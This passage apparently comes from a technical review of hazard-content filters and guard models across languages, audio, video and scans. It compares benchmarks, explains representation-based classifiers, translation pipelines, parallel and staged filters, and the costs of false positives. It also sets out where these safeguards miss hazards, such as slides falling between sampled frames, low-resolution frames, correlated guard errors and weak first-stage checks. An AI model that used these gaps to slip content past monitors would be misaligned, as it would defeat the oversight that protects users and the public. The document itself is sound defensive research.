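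The paper's results allow a rough comparison between filtering speech and filtering its text. The Nemotron audio set appears to be a spoken version of Aegis 2.0, a text set with the same number of requests (1,928). GuardReasoner-Omni 7B scored 86.5 on the written requests and 80.3 on the spoken ones, while Qwen3-Omni scored 80.3 and 82.4. The best text guard, PolyGuard-Qwen, scored 87.3 on the written requests, higher than any model scored on the audio. Some of GuardReasoner-Omni's drop may come from its training, which included written Aegis examples. Still, when the harm is in the words, an accurate transcript seems to be at least as useful as the sound, though a poor transcript could easily be less useful.

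### Slides that fall between frames

Suppose a one-hour lecture on dyeing wool includes a slide with the temperature and time for each dye. The lecturer says only, "These are the settings we use," and moves on after five seconds, so the transcript contains none of the settings.

A filter that scores one frame every ten seconds checks 360 frames of this lecture. If it takes frames at 20:10 and 20:20, and the slide is on screen from 20:12 to 20:17, it misses the slide completely. Gemini at its default rate would get about five frames of it. When the slide's timing is random, the chance that a filter samples it is:

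chance of sampling a slide = seconds on screen / seconds between frames

The chance is 100% if the slide stays up longer than the gap between frames. The table applies the formula to the five-second slide.

| Sampling of a one-hour lecture | Seconds between frames | Chance of sampling the slide |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 frames (Gemini's default rate) | 1 | 100% |
| 360 frames | 10 | 50% |
| 128 frames | 28 | 18% |
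| 16 frames | 225 | 2% |

The last two rows use settings from Zhu and colleagues' study. They trained GuardReasoner-Omni on at most 128 frames per video. They gave the image guards 16 evenly spaced frames and counted a video as harmful if a guard flagged any of them. Sixteen frames may be enough for a short clip, but a filter using that many would miss nearly half of the lecture slides that stay on screen for two minutes.

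A guard may also be unable to read a slide it samples. In training, Zhu and colleagues limited each video frame to 50,176 pixels, about 299 by 168 for a widescreen picture. A large title might be legible at that size, but a table of dye settings probably wouldn't be. They allowed still images 32 times as many pixels. Gemini's resolution is adjustable too, and Google notes that higher settings help it read fine text.

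For slides, a better method would be to detect when the picture changes and save each new slide as a full-resolution image. A lecture with 40 slides would then need about 40 images instead of 3,600 frames, although slides that appear line by line would need more. The filter could score each image together with the words spoken while it was on screen, as with a figure and its caption. If the developer gave the main model only the approved images and transcript instead of the video link, the model couldn't load a frame that the filter hadn't checked.

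This works less well for demonstrations, where the information may be in a hand movement that no single picture captures. For those passages, a video model could describe the actions in order, and the filter could score that description as it would a figure's description.

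## One guard model for all inputs or a separate filter for each

To filter hazardous text, images, audio and video, a developer can use one guard model for all of them or build a separate filter for each. A single guard can judge a slide together with the words spoken over it. Separate filters let the developer pick the best model for each format and replace one without changing the others. Some systems combine the two designs by converting every input into a common form, such as English text, and running one classifier on the result.

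### How Omni-UBench tests unified guards

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, tested 15 models as guards for all four kinds of input. Its 183,977 samples come from 37 public datasets. About 22% of the samples are harmless, and more than half are deliberate attempts to defeat safety measures.

Each model gets three scores out of 100. Safety measures how well it recognises harmful inputs, and utility is the share of ordinary harmless inputs that it passes. Reliability comes from two tests in which every input is harmless, so any flag is a false positive. One test pairs harmless pictures, recordings and videos with instructions worded like those in attack datasets. The other replaces the original inputs with blank images, silence or meaningless text. The balanced score is the geometric mean of all three:

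balanced score = (safety × utility × reliability)^(1/3)

A very low score on one measure reduces this total more than it would reduce an ordinary average.

Two of the guards have been called OmniGuard. Verma, Hines and colleagues released the first in May 2025 and later renamed it MultiGuard. The OmniGuard-7B in the table is a reasoning guard that another team introduced in December 2025, in a paper also called *OmniGuard*.

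| Model | Safety | Utility | Reliability | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5, a general model | 85.3 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model | 88.6 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 87.6 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 67.1 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, further trained as a guard | 87.2 | 95.0 | 76.2 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, a general model | 73.5 | 94.0 | 88.6 | 84.9 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 85.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 77.7 |
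| MultiGuard | 83.5 | 96.3 | 26.4 | 59.7 |

The two best models are general-purpose models with no guard training. Training Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guard raised its safety score by about 14 points but lowered its reliability by 12. OmniGuard-7B came third because it rarely flags anything harmless, although its safety score is the lowest in the table. Misses matter most for a hazard filter, so Gemini or the trained Qwen model would be a better choice.

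The benchmark consists of requests to a model, which count as unsafe if they seek harmful content or instructions. Weapons fall under a broad physical harm category. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles technical documents, but they show how well a single model handles different formats.

### Where the unified guards fail

The main reason to use one guard for all inputs is that a hazard can be split between formats, as with a plot and its caption. However, a guard that accepts two inputs may still fail to work out what they mean together. The SIUO dataset tests this with 150 image-text pairs in which the image and the text are harmless separately but unsafe together. On average, the 15 models caught only 39% of them. OmniGuard-7B caught 8%, MiMo-V2.5 58% and Gemini 71%. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B did best of these, at 73%, but it also flagged 21% of harmless image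 questions, 37% of harmless voice questions and 47% of harmless video questions.

The models did worst on video. On one set of harmful videos without accompanying text, recall was 65% for MiMo-V2.5, 26% for OmniGuard-7B and 8% for GuardReasoner-Omni-7B. On a different video set, GuardReasoner-Omni-7B had an F1 of 0.97, so a high score on one set may not carry over to another. Average recall across the models was 42% for video alone, 76% for video with text and 93% for video with text and audio, probably because the words revealed most of the harm.

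Some guards also react to the wording of the request more than to the file. When harmless pictures came with instructions worded like those in attack datasets, GuardReasoner-Omni-7B flagged 74% of them and MultiGuard 84%, compared with 3% for OmniGuard-7B. Llama Guard 3's verdicts on web pages also depended heavily on the request.

A guard with narrower coverage may avoid some of these problems. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, describe NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter guard, which judges text and images in 12 languages and can apply rules supplied by the developer. They report that it is broadly competitive with specialised guards. It would still need a transcript to judge audio.

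### A classifier inside the main model

MultiGuard doesn't run a separate guard model. It uses the main model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes an input. Verma and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Microsoft, looked for the layer that represents a sentence and its translation most alike. They gave each layer a score:

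layer score = average similarity of translated pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

In Llama 3.3 70B, the score peaked at layer 57 of 81. The team then trained a small network to separate harmful from harmless requests using only the numbers from that layer. Because the main model had already processed each request, the network needed just 2,800 English examples and their translations. In one comparison, using other layers lowered accuracy by 5 to 14 points.

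The team compared pictures with their captions using Molmo-7B, and recordings with their transcripts using LLaMA-Omni 8B. Text, images and audio therefore each had a separate classifier, built on a different model. This is evidence that the method works for all three, but not that one classifier can cover them all.

MultiGuard was 81.9% accurate on translated requests in languages outside its training set, compared with 75.1% for a version of PolyGuard further trained on the same languages. It was 95.4% accurate on images with a text request, compared with 88.7% for the best earlier guard. Its accuracy on spoken requests was 93.1%.

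Verma and colleagues report that MultiGuard beats the strongest earlier guard by 11.57 points overall on multilingual tests, but that figure matches its lead over PolyGuard. The stricter version of AegisGuard scored higher than PolyGuard on the same tests, and MultiGuard beats it by only about five points.

The choice of test sets also favours a guard that flags too much. A classifier that flagged almost nothing scored close to 0% on nine of the 13 text sets, so those nine appear to contain only harmful items. On the four sets that mix harmful and harmless text, PolyGuard was one to three points more accurate than MultiGuard.

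Wang and colleagues' results support this concern. They rebuilt MultiGuard on a single model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and their version flagged 79% of blank images, 84% of silent recordings and 55% of blank videos. It also caught 98% of the harmful videos that other guards mostly missed, but a guard that flags half of blank videos will catch many harmful ones by chance. The original may do better, but Verma and colleagues trained their image classifier on 3,024 harmful examples and only 517 harmless ones, an imbalance that could also make it flag too much.

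### A newer version of the same idea

*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, also uses the main model's representations, but it combines several layers and weights them separately for each token. Its average F1 on text requests was 0.836, about the same as the best separate guard in the comparison (0.834). On requests with images, it scored 0.741, compared with 0.474 for Llama Guard 4.

Its developers also tested guards on questions from WMDP, the proxy for dangerous knowledge. The table shows each guard's F1 on those questions and the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests it flagged. The PGuard row shows its simplest version, which scores each token without keeping a running summary of earlier ones.

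| Guard | Uses the main model's representations | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard on Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 0.546 | 0.752 | 0.583 | 16.1% |
| SIREN | Yes | 0.626 | 0.793 | 0.301 | 22.4% |
| GradSafe | Yes | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.056 | 10.4% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | No | 0.210 | 0.730 | 0.232 | 4.0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | No | 0.124 | 0.623 | 0.240 | 6.3% |
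| Qwen3Guard-Gen | No | 0.085 | 0.463 | 0.156 | 10.3% |

PGuard and SIREN caught far more of the biology questions than the separate guards did, but they also flagged more harmless requests than any other guard, so part of their lead may come from a lower threshold. GradSafe's near-zero scores show that access to the main model isn't enough. Even PGuard's F1 of 0.546 on biology means a recall of only 38% if the test counted every question as hazardous.

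A stronger main model doesn't always improve such a guard either. PGuard's simplest version averaged 0.833 on weapons and cybersecurity with a 9-billion-parameter main model, but only 0.765 with a 122-billion-parameter one. The developer also has to retrain the classifier for each new main model.

In retrieval, both systems can score a page only after the main model has processed it, so the developer would first have to run the model on the page outside the conversation. This extra run would use up much of the time these designs save. A company that builds on another developer's closed model usually can't use these designs because it has no access to the model's representations.

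### Thirteen training languages for a hundred

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) try to cover many languages with a small separate model, without training data in each language. They started with XLM-RoBERTa, which was pre-trained on text in 100 languages. They translated a set of prompts into all 100, averaged the model's representations for each language and sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages. They then trained the guard on one or two widely used languages from each group, 13 in total. The larger version has about 0.5 billion parameters.

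The larger version averaged an F1 of 86.3 in English across six sets of requests. In 11 low-resource languages outside the training set, it averaged 84.8, ranging from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese. Training on a low-resource language brought little or no benefit. A model trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for a model trained on Assamese, and 86.1 in Sindhi, compared with 85.6 for a model trained on Sindhi. Training on a language from the same group mattered more. Across six South Asian languages, a model trained on Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained on Chinese scored 82.7.

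These results probably overstate how well CREST would handle real documents. Much of its training and test text was machine-translated, as with IndicGuard. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected dataset, the larger version of CREST had an F1 of only 56.8, compared with 76.6 for DuoGuard, a guard of similar size. Bansal and Mishra describe this result as a sign of the gap between translated and naturally collected text. They also report individual scores for only a minority of the 100 languages.

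The F1 scores understate the misses here too. HarmBench, one of the six sets, contains only harmful requests, so CREST's English F1 of 86.9 on it corresponds to a recall of 77%.

### Translating before classifying

The simplest way to extend an English classifier to other languages is to translate everything into English first. The filter then misses hazards lost in translation as well as those the classifier fails to catch. If translation preserves the hazard in 90% of hazardous documents and the classifier catches 90% of those, recall is 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, assuming the classifier never flags a document whose hazard was lost.

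In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a system of this kind for 132 languages. One module detects the language, a second translates the text into English, and a third writes an assessment before giving its verdict. For the translator, they extended mBART-50, a 2020 model that covers about 50 languages. To test the system, they used Google to translate 500 English replies into the other languages.

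| Measure | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 70.4% |
| Recall on unsafe replies | 96% | 65% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 23% |

If X-Guard never flags a reply whose hazard the translation destroyed, the translation step preserved the hazard in 0.65 / 0.96, or 68%, of cases. The true share may be lower, because garbled translations also led X-Guard to flag many harmless replies. Suppose it flags replies that have lost their hazard 23% of the time, as it does harmless ones. The preserved share p then follows from:

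0.65 = 0.96 × p + 0.23 × (1 − p)

This gives p = 0.58. Some of the loss may have occurred when Google produced the test text, which X-Guard can't repair.

Upadhayay and Behzadan trace X-Guard's low scores in several languages to specific translation failures, and they call the translator an added point of failure. The languages with low scores weren't always the ones with little training text. X-Guard was 85% accurate in Hindi but only 70% in French, while Llama Guard 3 was 73% accurate in Hindi and 87% in French. Upadhayay and Behzadan describe X-Guard as a proof of concept that needs more work before it is deployed.

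A developer could now replace the 2020 translator with a much better model and keep the classifier, but it is unknown whether that would bring other languages close to the English result. Neither X-Guard nor CREST appears in Omni-UBench or among the 12 guards in PGuard's comparison, so the evidence for both still comes mainly from their own developers.

### Two filters in parallel

A developer can also run two filters on the same page and block it if either one flags it. If each misses 10% of hazardous pages and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If their errors are correlated, with correlation r, and each has a miss rate of m, the combined miss rate is:

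both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

The table applies this to two filters that each miss 10% of hazardous pages and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, assuming the same correlation for both kinds of error.

| Correlation | Hazardous pages missed by both | Harmless pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.8% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 8.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Adding a second filter nearly doubles the false-positive rate if the two filters' errors are independent. Even a modest correlation between their errors almost triples the combined miss rate compared with independent errors, and if the correlation is perfect, the second filter catches nothing the first one misses.

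Research on legal questions suggests that language models' errors are far from independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when they got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, compared with the 0.003% expected if each model had been wrong half the time and the errors had been independent. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Answering legal questions is a different task from classifying hazards, but there is even more reason to expect guards to fail together, because many share training data and underlying models.

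The calculation also assumes that both filters can read the page. A text filter misses every diagram without words, so the combined miss rate on those diagrams is the same as the image filter's alone. Both filters still contribute false positives on pages that contain text and pictures.

A second guard that checks only what the first one flagged can remove false positives, but it can't catch anything the first guard missed. In PGuard's tests of this setup, all the improvement came from fewer false positives. On one set of ordinary chatbot replies, adding the second guard reduced the share blocked from 0.215% to 0.056%. This setup helps only if the first guard already has high recall.

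### Which parts to share

Independent errors help when two filters check the same item, but they hurt when separate filters check copies of the same information in different formats. Suppose a lecture exists as both a transcript and a video, and each filter catches 90% of such items. If their errors are independent, at least one copy gets through 19% of the time. A single guard that always makes the same decision on both would let the information through only 10% of the time. But any hazard it doesn't recognise gets through in every format.

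A single guard is also easier to keep consistent, because a developer has to add a rule about a new hazard only once, while separate filters may end up with different rules. OpenAI's moderation service already has this problem, since its "illicit" categories apply to text but not images. But an update to a single guard can change its behaviour in every format, as the trained Qwen model's loss of reliability suggests, so the developer would need to retest them all. With separate filters, testing only the one that changed may be enough.

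Systems that convert inputs to text are the easiest to audit, because a reviewer can read the translation or transcript and tell whether the conversion lost the hazard or the classifier misjudged it. A score computed from internal representations doesn't show which of these happened. Written explanations help less than they seem to. For example, X-Guard's training rewarded correct formatting, an assessment of at least three sentences, and the correct verdict, but not sound reasoning.

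Having the main model read for the guard helps mainly by narrowing the gap between what the two can understand. Lee and colleagues tested 13 models from 2025 and 2026 on MultiJail and found that the safety gap between high- and low-resource languages had largely closed for frontier models. This finding concerns how models answer requests, but it suggests that an older separate filter may now be the weaker safeguard in low-resource languages.

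The drawback is that the filter may miss the same inputs that the main model fails to refuse. If the model doesn't represent a passage as dangerous, a classifier that uses the model's representations may not flag it, and the model may then answer freely. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines safeguards around one model, including a guard model and two classifiers that read the main model's internal states. It treats correlated failure as something to measure rather than assume, because some inputs may be hard for every safeguard.

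For most retrieved material, the best compromise is probably for the main model to put the source into words, as with scans, figures and lectures, and for a separate text classifier trained on technical documents to score the result. The 81% calculation still applies to this design, but a strong main model should lose fewer hazards in conversion than X-Guard's translator did. A developer with access to the model's representations could also run a classifier like PGuard's in parallel, which might catch hazards that the written version leaves out.

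## The cost of covering more languages and formats

A filter that covers more languages and formats costs more to run and may block more harmless material. *HaloGuard 1.0* (Sangameswaran, S and Lenin, 2026), a technical report from July, describes how a team extended an English guard model to 46 other languages and what went wrong. The model judges only users' prompts, not retrieved documents, but a developer who translates training data for a retrieval hazard filter could easily run into the same problems.

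### From English to 46 more languages

In early tests, the guard missed far more harmful prompts in translation than in English. The team then translated the harmful training examples but not the safe ones, so the guard learned to associate non-Latin scripts with danger. For example, it rated the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

The remedy was to translate examples in pairs. Each harmful prompt in the English data had a harmless counterpart with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. For example, a request for help with arson might be paired with a question about fire investigation. Once both existed in Chinese, the script no longer indicated whether a prompt was harmful.

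With so many languages, the translations began to crowd out the English data. In one build, translated safe prompts reached 65.6% of the pool, and the guard caught fewer harmful prompts in English. Sangameswaran and colleagues call the 65.6% figure a loose observation because the categories they counted overlapped, and they don't report how far English recall fell. They limited each language except English to eight examples for each of the 2,940 content subcategories. In the final data, translated safe prompts made up 44.7% and English prompts 37.3%.

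Some of the translations were also unusable. Models sometimes refused to translate a harmful prompt, and an early version of the pipeline stored one such refusal, in Swahili, as a harmless example. The team added a filter that compares each translation with 16 typical refusal phrases. They also added one that removes repetitive text, which affected over 27% of one model's output in Yoruba.

A separate model checked whether each harmful translation kept the original's intent. In a pilot with Amharic, this checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that the refusal filter and a manual review had found accurate. The team switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. This kept good translations, but the remaining filters detect only refusals and repetition. A fluent translation that lost the harmful request would pass both, and the guard would be trained to treat a harmless prompt as harmful.

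Computing was a small part of the work. Training the smaller version of the guard took eight hours on two H100 processors, but the translated data had to be corrected repeatedly.

### Remaining errors in Hindi and Thai

The table shows both versions' errors on prompts from PolyGuardPrompts, the 17-language test that Kumar and colleagues built.

| Language group | False positives, 0.8 billion parameters | Misses | False positives, 4 billion parameters | Misses |
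|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

The remedies seem to have worked for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, where the false-positive rate is about the same as in English. An unfamiliar script can't fully explain the errors in Hindi and Thai, just as it can't fully explain HaloGuard 2.0's misses.

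Sangameswaran and colleagues partly blame the false positives in South and Southeast Asian languages on a shortage of harmful training examples. These made up 28.7% of the data for South Asian languages and 30.1% for Southeast Asian ones, compared with 45.4% for English. But the share was even lower for European languages (26.7%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), which have far fewer false positives. A larger model doesn't fully solve the problem either. The 4-billion-parameter version took 31 hours to train and flagged somewhat fewer harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai, but it missed more harmful ones.

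The report gives no error rates for the other 30 languages, including all seven African ones. The team had also switched off the checker for three of those seven.

The researchers reviewed 1,420 of the guard's errors on English benchmarks against their own rules and attributed 77% of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks. Someone independent should check that conclusion, because it favours a product in which the researchers have a commercial interest. They accepted 97% of the false positives as real errors, which makes the high false-positive rates in Hindi and Thai more credible.

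### How false positives add up in a search

A research agent reads many documents for one task, so even a low false-positive rate affects many tasks. The formula for the chance of wrongly blocking a long file also gives the chance of losing at least one harmless document, with documents in place of chunks. The table again assumes independent errors.

| False-positive rate | Tasks that lose at least one of 40 documents | Average number lost |
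|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.04 |
| 1% | 33% | 0.4 |
| 6.1% | 92% | 2.4 |

Many tasks involve more than 40 documents. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), searches by an OpenAI agent and an Anthropic agent returned about 99 and 105 source records per run, including some repeats, over 18 runs each. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly remove at least one document in 63% of tasks with 100 documents. An agent in *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) received an average of 183 documents per task on one benchmark and 871 on another.

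In its 18 runs in the first study, the Anthropic agent worked only from search results and never opened a page with its fetch tool. A filter on the fetch tool alone would have checked nothing.

In practice, errors are not independent. A filter might block nothing in a search about train timetables and ten papers in a search about vaccines. Fewer tasks would then lose a document than the formula predicts, but each affected task would lose more.

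Agents already cope with missing pages. *PatchScout* (2026), which describes a program that collects web pages on a theme, reports that about 19% of its page fetches failed, mostly because the site refused access or the page no longer existed. At that rate, an agent trying to fetch 40 pages would miss nearly eight even with no filter. The pages that a hazard filter blocks are likely to matter more, though, because they are concentrated in the subjects closest to the hazard, and a biologist may need those pages.

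### Why most flagged documents are harmless

Hazardous documents are rare in ordinary searches, so most of the documents a filter flags may be harmless even if it seems accurate. If b is the share of documents that are hazardous, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

HaloGuard 2.0 had an average recall of 92.5% and false-positive rate of 6.1% when Lenin and colleagues tested it on chat replies. These rates don't predict how it would do on documents and are used here only as an illustration. If one document in 1,000 were hazardous, a guard with these rates would catch about 92 of the 100 hazardous documents in a set of 100,000 and flag 6,094 harmless ones. Only 1.5% of the flagged documents would be hazardous. For half of them to be hazardous, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

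Given these numbers, human review is expensive. If a reviewer needs three minutes per document, finding one hazardous document takes about 3.3 hours. Using the guard's separate error rates for each language, it takes 2.5 hours in English and 8.3 hours in Hindi. Reviewers could check a sample of blocked documents afterwards, but an agent can't wait for human review during a search.

### A budget for one research task

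Suppose an agent reads 30 English web pages of 5,000 tokens each, five pages in other languages of 20,000 characters each, four scanned reports of 20 pages each and a one-hour lecture. The documents contain 60 figures and the lecture has 40 slides. The filter turns everything into English text and then runs a hazard classifier on it.

The budget below uses list prices from Mistral AI's *Pricing*, as of August 2026, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing*. It assumes that Mistral Medium 3.5, a general model, uses 1,500 tokens to read each image and 300 to describe it.

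| Step | Amount | List price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR | 80 pages | $4 per 1,000 pages | $0.32 |
| Translation | 100,000 characters | $20 per million characters | $2.00 |
| Speech recognition | 60 minutes | $0.003 per minute | $0.18 |
| Describing figures and slides | 100 images | about $0.0045 per image | $0.45 |
| Classifying all the text | 265,000 tokens | $0.10 per million tokens | $0.03 |
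| Total | | | $2.98 |

Classifying only the English web pages would cost 1.5 cents, so full coverage would cost about 200 times as much. Nearly all of the extra cost comes from converting the material rather than classifying it. Twelve web searches at Mistral AI's price cost $0.36, and having Medium 3.5 read the 265,000 tokens once costs about $0.40. At these prices, the filter would cost several times as much as the searching and reading it protects.

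Translation accounts for two thirds of the total but covers only five of the 40 documents. A general model could do it for much less. If those five take 40,000 tokens in their original languages and 25,000 in English, Medium 3.5 would translate them for about $0.25, reducing the total to $1.23. A classifier that works directly in those languages would remove the translation cost. OCR can be cheaper too, since Google Cloud listed it at $1.50 per 1,000 pages in 2025.

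Scoring video directly is the most expensive option. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists content moderation of stored video at $0.10 per minute, or $6 for the lecture. Transcribing the lecture and describing its 40 slides costs about $0.36. AWS also moderates single images for $0.001 each, which is cheaper than having Medium 3.5 describe them, but moderation labels give a hazard classifier much less information than a description does.

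### Added delay

PatchScout's page fetches took 0.75 seconds on average and its search calls 2.01 seconds. One of its language-model calls took 4.02 seconds. A filter that made a call of that length for each of 40 documents, four at a time, would add about 40 seconds to the task. PatchScout also ran four calls at a time, because running more in parallel made each one slower.

A small classifier is faster. HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 milliseconds of processor time per token when it screens 64 replies at once, or 1.9 seconds for a page of 5,000 tokens. That figure is for replies that arrive one token at a time. The guard could finish a web page sooner by processing many tokens together, since the whole page is available at the start, but Lenin and colleagues don't report a time for this.

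Scans and recorded lectures have to be converted to text before they can be classified, so the two delays add up. Mistral AI's *OCR 4* offers half-price OCR for files submitted in batches, but this doesn't suit an agent that needs a page immediately. A developer could use batch processing to screen popular documents in advance and store the results, as long as the system screens a document again whenever the document or the classifier changes.

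### Sending only doubtful documents to a costly check

Developers already reduce the cost of screening conversations by doing it in stages. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip design, Anthropic screens all traffic with a very simple classifier on Claude's internal representations and sends flagged traffic to a stronger check. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to computing costs, and the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month. OpenAI similarly uses a fast topic classifier followed by a reasoning model.

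*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes two ways to combine a check that uses little compute with a second that uses more. In confirmation, the second check runs only on what the first flagged and can overturn those flags. In screening, it runs only on what the first passed and can catch what the first missed. Screening is better for recall but saves little compute, because the first check passes most documents. If the first check flags 6%, the second must still process the other 94%.

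*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a compromise with two thresholds, in which the cheap classifier decides the clear cases at both ends and a language model judges those in between. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) finds that a wider middle band costs more but misses less. The width of the band also has to suit the threshold it is centered on. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 on either side sends only documents that score between 0.10 and 0.20 to the language model, while a margin of 0.15 sends everything from 0 to 0.30. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier had a threshold of 0.0105, so a margin of 0.0105 would send every document below the threshold to the language model.

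Staging saves money on conversion only if the cheap check can run without the expensive conversion. For the 40-document task, a multilingual classifier could score the foreign pages untranslated, cheap OCR could read the scans, and a small model could describe the images. This would cost about $0.37, including the lecture's transcript. If a fifth of the material then went through the full process, the total would be about $0.97, a third of the original budget.

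The saving may reduce recall, because in most staged designs the heavier check never receives what the lighter one confidently passes. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this for web attacks, with a first stage that forwarded a fifth of the traffic. On a type of attack new to the trained classifiers, the full system caught 19% with a simple word-pattern model as its first stage and 79% with ModernBERT, compared with 99% when the stronger model checked everything. With a rule-based first stage, the system caught 97% of this type but only 29% of another, because the rules scored most of those attacks zero.

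*WebOverlay* (2026) reports a similar loss in a system that detects pop-ups covering web pages. Halving the number of pages sent to the stronger model lost about a third of the true cases, and the paper recommends running the stronger model on every page when misses matter. Neither study concerns hazardous documents, but both give reason not to use a lightweight first stage on material it handles badly. A developer could use the lightweight check for English prose and send every scan, and every page in a language the check handles badly, straight to the full process.

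A first stage that checks only a document's subject can also raise precision. Suppose it keeps every hazardous document and removes 98% of the harmless ones. About one in 21 of the remaining documents would be hazardous, and with the same illustrative error rates, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous would rise from 1.5% to 43%. The real gain would be smaller, because harmless documents on a sensitive subject are the hardest to judge, and the first stage may keep many of them, as the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist did with general biology papers.

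### Who loses harmless material

Wrong blocks mainly affect people whose work is close to a hazard, such as virologists, toxicologists and emergency doctors. They lose even more sources if the filter has a higher false-positive rate in their language. A doctor who searches in Thai may not notice that a source was blocked, because the agent can write a fluent answer from the remaining sources without mentioning it.

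Research on refusals gives some idea of how unequal this can be. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared models' refusals in English and several Indic languages. In all 20 comparisons, the model refused harmless prompts more often in the Indic language. For harmful prompts, only ten comparisons showed a significant difference, some with more refusals in English and others with more in the Indic language, so the extra refusals of harmless prompts came with no consistent gain in safety.

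HaloGuard 1.0's gap of 46 points between English and Hindi is not typical of all guards. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that the false-positive rate of five small guards rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points in Swahili and Amharic. Refusals were also rare in *HealMed* (2026), a test with medical questions. GPT-4o refused 1.5% of questions in Swahili, 2.0% in Zulu and none in English, while the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages.

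A separate threshold for each language wouldn't remove such a gap. It would only trade wrong blocks for misses, as HaloGuard 2.0's results in Hindi showed.

Appeals and audits depend on reviewers who can read the blocked document. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lets human annotators overrule an automatic judge on whether a model refused. A company without Amharic speakers can't do this for Amharic. Its reviewers would have to rely on a machine translation or the guard's explanation, and either may be wrong.

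Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* shows how misleading the explanations can be. The team used three guards to evaluate chatbots' answers to questions from asylum seekers in English and Farsi, and a researcher fluent in Farsi scored the same answers. One guard's explanation faulted an answer for using several names and terms that appeared nowhere in it. Another guard's explanation described an answer as discouraging someone from seeking medical help, although it contained no such advice. Such fabrications were more common when Farsi was involved. A reviewer who couldn't read Farsi would have no easy way to spot them.

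### Weighing a wrong block against a miss

A high rate of wrong blocks can still be acceptable if a miss is bad enough. Ignoring the cost of running the filter, blocking flagged documents is worthwhile if one miss does more harm than this number of wrong blocks:

break-even number = ((1 − b) × f) / (b × r)

If one document in 1,000 is hazardous, the number is 66 at HaloGuard 2.0's average error rates, 49 at its error rates for English, and 164 at those for Hindi.

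The harm of a miss is very hard to estimate. Suppose a wrong block costs a user $1 in lost time, and one in a million hazardous documents that reach a model contributes to a $1 billion disaster. The expected harm of a miss is then $1,000, and the filter is clearly worthwhile in both English and Hindi. But someone who could find and use the document without the model might cause the same harm anyway. If the filter prevents only a twentieth of the harm, a miss costs $50, which barely justifies the filter in English and doesn't justify it in Hindi.

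Under the same assumptions, if translating Hindi pages gave them the English false-positive rate, it would save about eight cents per page by reducing wrong blocks. In the earlier budget, translating a page cost about five cents with a general model and 40 cents with Google Cloud's service, so only the general model would be worth using for that saving alone.

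## Measuring missed hazards without a hazardous test set

To measure a filter's recall directly, testers need documents that they know to be hazardous. Covering each language and format requires such documents in every combination of the two. A collection of weapons information in 17 languages, saved as web pages, scans, figures and recordings, would itself be dangerous. Researchers have so far limited the risk by restricting access, as with HarmURLBench, or by testing proxy knowledge, as with WMDP.

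Sampling live traffic is hardly practical. In the earlier illustration with HaloGuard 2.0's error rates, about 93,800 of the 100,000 documents would pass, including seven or eight hazardous ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 12,500 of them to find one miss. Reviewing blocked documents takes much less time, but it finds only false positives.

### Anthropic's filter for training data

Anthropic faced this problem when it tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). It had no labelled documents for testing its classifiers, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A version of the same model trained only to be helpful wrote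 the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions.

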